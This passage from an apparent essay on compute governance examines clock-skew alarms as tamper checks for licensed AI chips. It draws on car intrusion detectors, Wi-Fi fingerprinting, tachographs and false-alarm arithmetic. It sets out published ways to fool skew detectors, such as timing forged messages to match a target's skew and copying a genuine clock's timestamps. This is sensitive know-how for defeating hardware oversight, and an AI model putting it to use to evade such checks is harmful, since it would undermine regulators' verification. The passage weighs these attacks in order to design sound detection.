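1. It predicts the arrival times from the average interval in the previous batch, and calculates the average difference between the predicted and actual times.
2. It adds the size of that difference to a running total, the accumulated offset.
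3. It compares the total with a line fitted to the earlier totals. The slope of this line is the estimated skew, and the distance from the line is the error.
4. It adjusts the slope slightly to reduce the error.
5. It enters the error into a CUSUM calculation with a threshold of 5.

The fourth step gradually reduces the weight of old data. For a message that repeats every 20 milliseconds, a batch's weight halves in about nine minutes.

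Cho and Shin set κ to 5, ten times the value in the example above. With that setting, the daily reports would never have raised an alarm, because no error was larger than 2.5 standard deviations. The same setting can work in the car because the detector measures each error from a line through the accumulated offset, and that error keeps growing after the skew changes.

To keep an attack from altering the baseline, the detector updates its record of normal errors only when the new error is within three standard deviations. A chip verifier would need a similar rule, because its baseline has to be updated as crystals age. An owner could exploit the rule by changing the clock's rate so slowly that every error stays within the limit, but a steady change of 5 ppm over a year would shift the clock by little more than a minute, as with an ageing crystal. The verifier can also keep the factory measurement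 as a second, fixed baseline with wider limits.

Cho and Shin measured skews of between 78 and 266 ppm for four units in a 2013 Honda Accord, and messages from the same unit gave the same skew. In data from a Toyota Camry, two units had skews only 3% apart. For such cases they added a second check, which tests whether the offsets of two messages from the same unit vary together from batch to batch. In the Honda, the correlation was 0.92 for two messages from one unit and almost zero for messages from different units. When they simulated an attacker with exactly the right skew, the skew check missed it, but the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.12 and the second check raised an alarm.

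They added 300 simulated attacks of each of four kinds to 30 minutes of traffic from the Honda, about 2.25 million messages, and measured the error rates. A perfectly timed masquerade was the hardest to detect. The skew check caught all 300 of these attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.055%, and adding the second check removed the false alarms.

A false-alarm rate of 0.055% can still produce frequent alarms. If it applies to each batch, a single message that repeats every 20 milliseconds would cause a false alarm about every 12 minutes. At the same rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips, each checked once a day, would produce about 55 false alarms a day. Using both checks produced no false alarms, but the test lasted only half an hour. That is 4,500 batches of such a message, so a true rate as high as 1 in 1,500 batches could still have produced none.

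### Imitating another unit's skew

Cho and Shin expected that an attacker might heat or cool a hacked unit until its skew matched the target's. Sagong, Ying and colleagues (2017), in *Cloaking the Clock*, found an easier way. An attacker can't change the crystal through software, but software decides when the unit sends its messages, and the detector has nothing else to go on. The attacker only has to send at the interval

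T ÷ (1 + S)

where T is the nominal interval and S is the target's skew relative to the attacker's own clock.

The attacker doesn't need to calculate S. In a bench test, the target sent a message every 100 milliseconds by its own clock. The attacking unit timed these messages with its clock, found that they arrived every 100.04 milliseconds, and sent its forged messages at that interval. The apparent skew hardly changed, whereas without the adjustment it jumped from −119 to +275 ppm and the detector raised an alarm. The attack succeeded in every hardware trial of the skew check, both on the bench and in a Chevrolet Camaro converted to a hybrid.

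Sagong and colleagues also found that the 2016 detector adds up the sizes of the offsets and ignores their signs, so random variation adds to the total instead of cancelling. For one message in the Toyota data, the estimated skew fell from 273 to 151 ppm when they increased the batch size from 20 messages to 30. This fault probably helps explain why so many of the car skews were several times the usual cutting tolerance of a crystal. They built an improved detector that uses NTP's definition of offset, and its estimates hardly depended on the batch size. The difference mattered in the Camaro, where their copy of the original detector accepted forged messages whose interval was wrong by as much as 1%.

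The improved detector left the attacker less room for error but did not stop the attack. In bench tests, the range of adjustments that passed at least 95% of the time was 11.5 microseconds wide for a 40-second attack and 2.5 microseconds wide for a two-minute attack. On a 100-millisecond interval, those widths correspond to 115 and 25 ppm. A verifier that watches a chip for months could demand a much closer match, up to the point where temperature changes became the main source of error.

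The correlation check was harder to defeat. The attacker sent each forged message immediately after a related message from the target, so that the two varied together. With the alarm threshold at a correlation of 0.8, the attack succeeded in about 95% of trials. Sagong and colleagues could raise the threshold to 0.975 without causing false alarms, which cut the success rate to 89% against the original detector and 80% against the improved one. But the check applies to few messages. In the Camaro, 81% of the message pairs from the same unit had a correlation below 0.6, and only pairs that always arrived one after the other exceeded 0.9.

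The attacker also has to take over at the right moment. In the Camaro, the improved detector raised no alarm if the first forged message was up to 1.8 milliseconds early or 0.5 milliseconds late. On the bench, the skew of the attacker's own crystal slowly fell as the board warmed up, which left less tolerance on one side.

An attacker in a car wants to pass as another unit and can do so by matching its skew. But the owner of a licensed chip gains no extra time from a clock that always shows its normal skew. For the owner, a forged skew is useful for hiding something else, such as an emulator that signs with a stolen key. It could also hide a signal generator that slows down only while the chip is offline, though the offset would then be wrong at the next report.

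### Copying a wireless clock

Wi-Fi access points broadcast short messages called beacons several times a second, each with a timestamp in microseconds. Jana and Kasera (2010), in *On Fast and Accurate Detection of Unauthorized Wireless Access Points*, used these timestamps to recognise fake access points by their clock skew. They argued that an attacker could not forge the skew without causing delays that would reveal the attack.

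Arackaparambil, Bratus and colleagues (2010), in *On the Reliability of Wireless Fingerprinting using Clock Skews*, forged an access point's clock skew by continually copying its clock. They configured one wireless card to act simultaneously as a client of the real access point and as a fake access point. Each time a genuine beacon arrived, their modified driver wrote its timestamp into the card's timer, and the card then used that timer to timestamp its own beacon. In one measurement, the real access point had a skew of 16.79 ppm and the fake one had a skew of 16.78 ppm.

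The copying left small irregularities, because the fake clock ran at its own rate between beacons and jumped at each update. Arackaparambil and colleagues measured them in two ways. One was the height at which the fitted line crosses the vertical axis, which should be close to zero and was usually further from it for the fake. The other was the jitter, the average change in offset from one beacon to the next:

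jitter = (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|) ÷ (n − 1)

With beacons every 25 milliseconds, the jitter was 0.5 microseconds for the real access point and 3.1 for the fake. At 200-millisecond intervals, it was 3.4 and 3.9. The gap narrows because the real clock's skew alone moves the offset by about 3.4 microseconds in 200 milliseconds, which hides the irregularities.

Daily reports would therefore show nothing of this kind. A verifier could ask a chip for 100 readings in quick succession, but an internet connection whose delay varies by milliseconds would hide differences of a few microseconds, so the test would need a trusted timer in the same building.

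A forger also has to imitate how the skew responds to heat. Lanze, Panchenko and colleagues (2014), in *Letting the Puss in Boots Sweat*, proposed detecting fake access points by how their skew depends on temperature. The same idea applies to a chip whose maker has recorded how its board's skew varies with temperature. A replacement crystal with the same average skew would probably respond differently when the workload changed, unless the owner had learned the original curve and programmed it into a signal generator.

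### A clock alarm in lorries

Lorries and coaches in the European Union carry a tachograph, which records driving time so that inspectors can enforce limits on drivers' hours. Its clock alarm is aimed at haulage companies and drivers, who, like the owner of a licensed chip, have physical access to the device and may benefit from a false record.

Under EU Regulation 2016/799, as amended, a smart tachograph compares its internal clock with satellite time. If the two differ by more than a minute, it records a "time conflict" event with the internal clock's reading, then corrects the clock. It then records no further time conflicts for 12 hours. According to the European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023), newly registered vehicles have needed a smart tachograph since 15 June 2019, and a second version became mandatory on 21 August 2023.

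The tachograph's one-minute limit is much simpler than CUSUM. A clock running 8% slow reaches it in 12.5 minutes, while an ordinary crystal takes about two weeks. The tachograph does not record a time conflict if it has had no valid satellite signal for 30 days or more, probably because a clock that nobody has tampered with could easily be two minutes out by then.

A driver who blocks the signal to exploit the exception will trigger a different event, because the tachograph also records when a vehicle has driven for more than three hours without a satellite position. It also records power cuts longer than 200 milliseconds. Another event is recorded when a driver card's last removal is later than the current time, which suggests that somebody has set the clock back. These records are for an inspector to consider, and some will have innocent causes.

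Like any device that relies on satellite time, a smart tachograph can be fooled by a false signal. The second version is meant to prevent this by using Galileo's authenticated signals, but that service was late. According to Logistics UK's *Smart Tachograph 2*, the European Commission therefore permitted "transitional" tachographs that work without it. A licensed chip that compared its clock with an authenticated network server would be better protected than these transitional tachographs, as long as its owner left it connected.

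### Ten false alarms a day

Tachograph inspectors can check a lorry at the roadside, whereas checking an AI chip may mean sending people into a data centre in another country. The number of false alarms therefore matters a lot. Suppose 100,000 chips report once a day and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000 per report:

100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 false alarms a day

or 3,650 a year. If owners tampered with 50 chips in that year and the verifier detected all of them, only 50 of 3,700 alarms would be real, or 1.4%. An inspector who followed up every alarm would find nothing 73 times out of 74.

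The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to take another reading. This removes alarms caused by a brief network problem but not those with a lasting cause, such as a failed fan that will still be broken tomorrow. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in a row on the same chip would be one in 100 million, and the whole fleet would produce one such pair about every three years. Because some causes last, such pairs will be far more common than that.

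Temperature data can explain many of the remaining alarms. In the earlier example, the 20 ppm change expected in an overheated server would cause an error of 1,728 milliseconds a day, or 43 standard deviations. If the verifier knows the board's temperature curve to within 0.1 ppm, it can predict all but about 9 milliseconds of that error. The chip must sign the temperature sensor's readings, since otherwise the owner could fake them to explain a frequency change caused by a new crystal.

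The verifier can also subtract the median clock error of the chips on neighbouring boards from a chip's own error. If a cooling fault slows every clock in a rack by 3 ppm and one chip is 5 ppm slow, 2 ppm is unexplained. Errors in the verifier's own clock cancel as well, because the skew between two devices is very nearly the difference between their skews as measured by a third. When Arackaparambil and colleagues tested this rule, it predicted 6.29 ppm and a direct measurement gave 6.38 ppm.

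An owner could slow every chip in a building equally, as with TriHaRd's enclaves, and comparing neighbours would not reveal it. The verifier should therefore also compare each site's median with that site's own baseline, and raise an alarm if the whole site shifts.

Nobody has published the figures needed to say how much these checks would help with AI chips. The assumptions below are only illustrative, but they show how the numbers could fall:

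| Check | Assumed effect | False alarms per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One daily report | 1 in 10,000 reports | 10 | 3,650 |
| Repeated reading | Removes 70% | 3 | 1,095 |
| Temperature | Explains two-thirds of the rest | 1 | 365 |
| Neighbouring boards | Explain 80% of the rest | 0.2 | 73 |

Each check will also wrongly dismiss some real cases. If each of the three added checks dismisses 10% of the real cases that reach it, about 36 of the 50 tampered chips remain, alongside 73 false alarms, so about one alarm in three is real. If owners had tampered with only five chips that year, about one alarm in 20 would be real, with the same equipment and thresholds. Judging whether a false-alarm rate is low enough therefore requires some idea of how common tampering is.

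### When an alarm justifies an inspection

After an alarm in a car, Cho and Shin recommend that the detector first run the correlation check. Unless the affected unit is critical to safety, the detector should then consult other units or send the data away for diagnosis before it asks for new firmware and advises the driver to stop. A verifier of chips has more time, because a clock that is off by a few ppm does no harm in an afternoon. The verifier can ask for more readings, look at the reset counts, send timed challenges without warning and ask the owner for repair records before anyone travels to inspect the chip.

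A skew change of 2 ppm on one chip seems too weak to justify an inspection, even if none of these checks explains it. It most likely comes from an unrecorded repair or a faulty sensor. Stronger grounds would be a counter that goes backwards without a restart, or a clock that loses hours while the owner says the chip was running normally. A skew thousands of ppm outside the crystal's tolerance would also be hard to explain innocently.

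Several alarms at one site can together justify an inspection, even if none is convincing alone. In a fleet of 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, 0.2 false alarms a day across the fleet works out to about one per site every 500 days. If false alarms were independent, three in the same calendar month at any one site would happen only about once in 25 years across the whole fleet. A bad batch of replacement boards could still cause three, so the verifier should first ask about recent repairs. If the owner can't explain the alarms, an inspection would be reasonable.

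Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic. Clock alarms fit that aim if they lead to questions and visits. They would be a poor basis for automatic penalties, because every false alarm would disable a working chip. Ansari also notes that nobody has published false-positive rates for detecting AI training from power use, and that regulators need these rates before they base decisions on such detection. Regulators should also have false-positive rates for clock alarms before acting on them, and a chipmaker could collect the data fairly easily by running the alarm on its own machines for a year.

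An inspector who visits can look for a replaced crystal or a wire from a signal generator, and measure the chip's skew against a trusted clock. But an owner given a week's notice may have put the original crystal back. The inspector would then find no sign of tampering and a skew that matches the factory record but not last month's reports, and would have to decide whether the owner had tampered with the clock or the alarm had been false.
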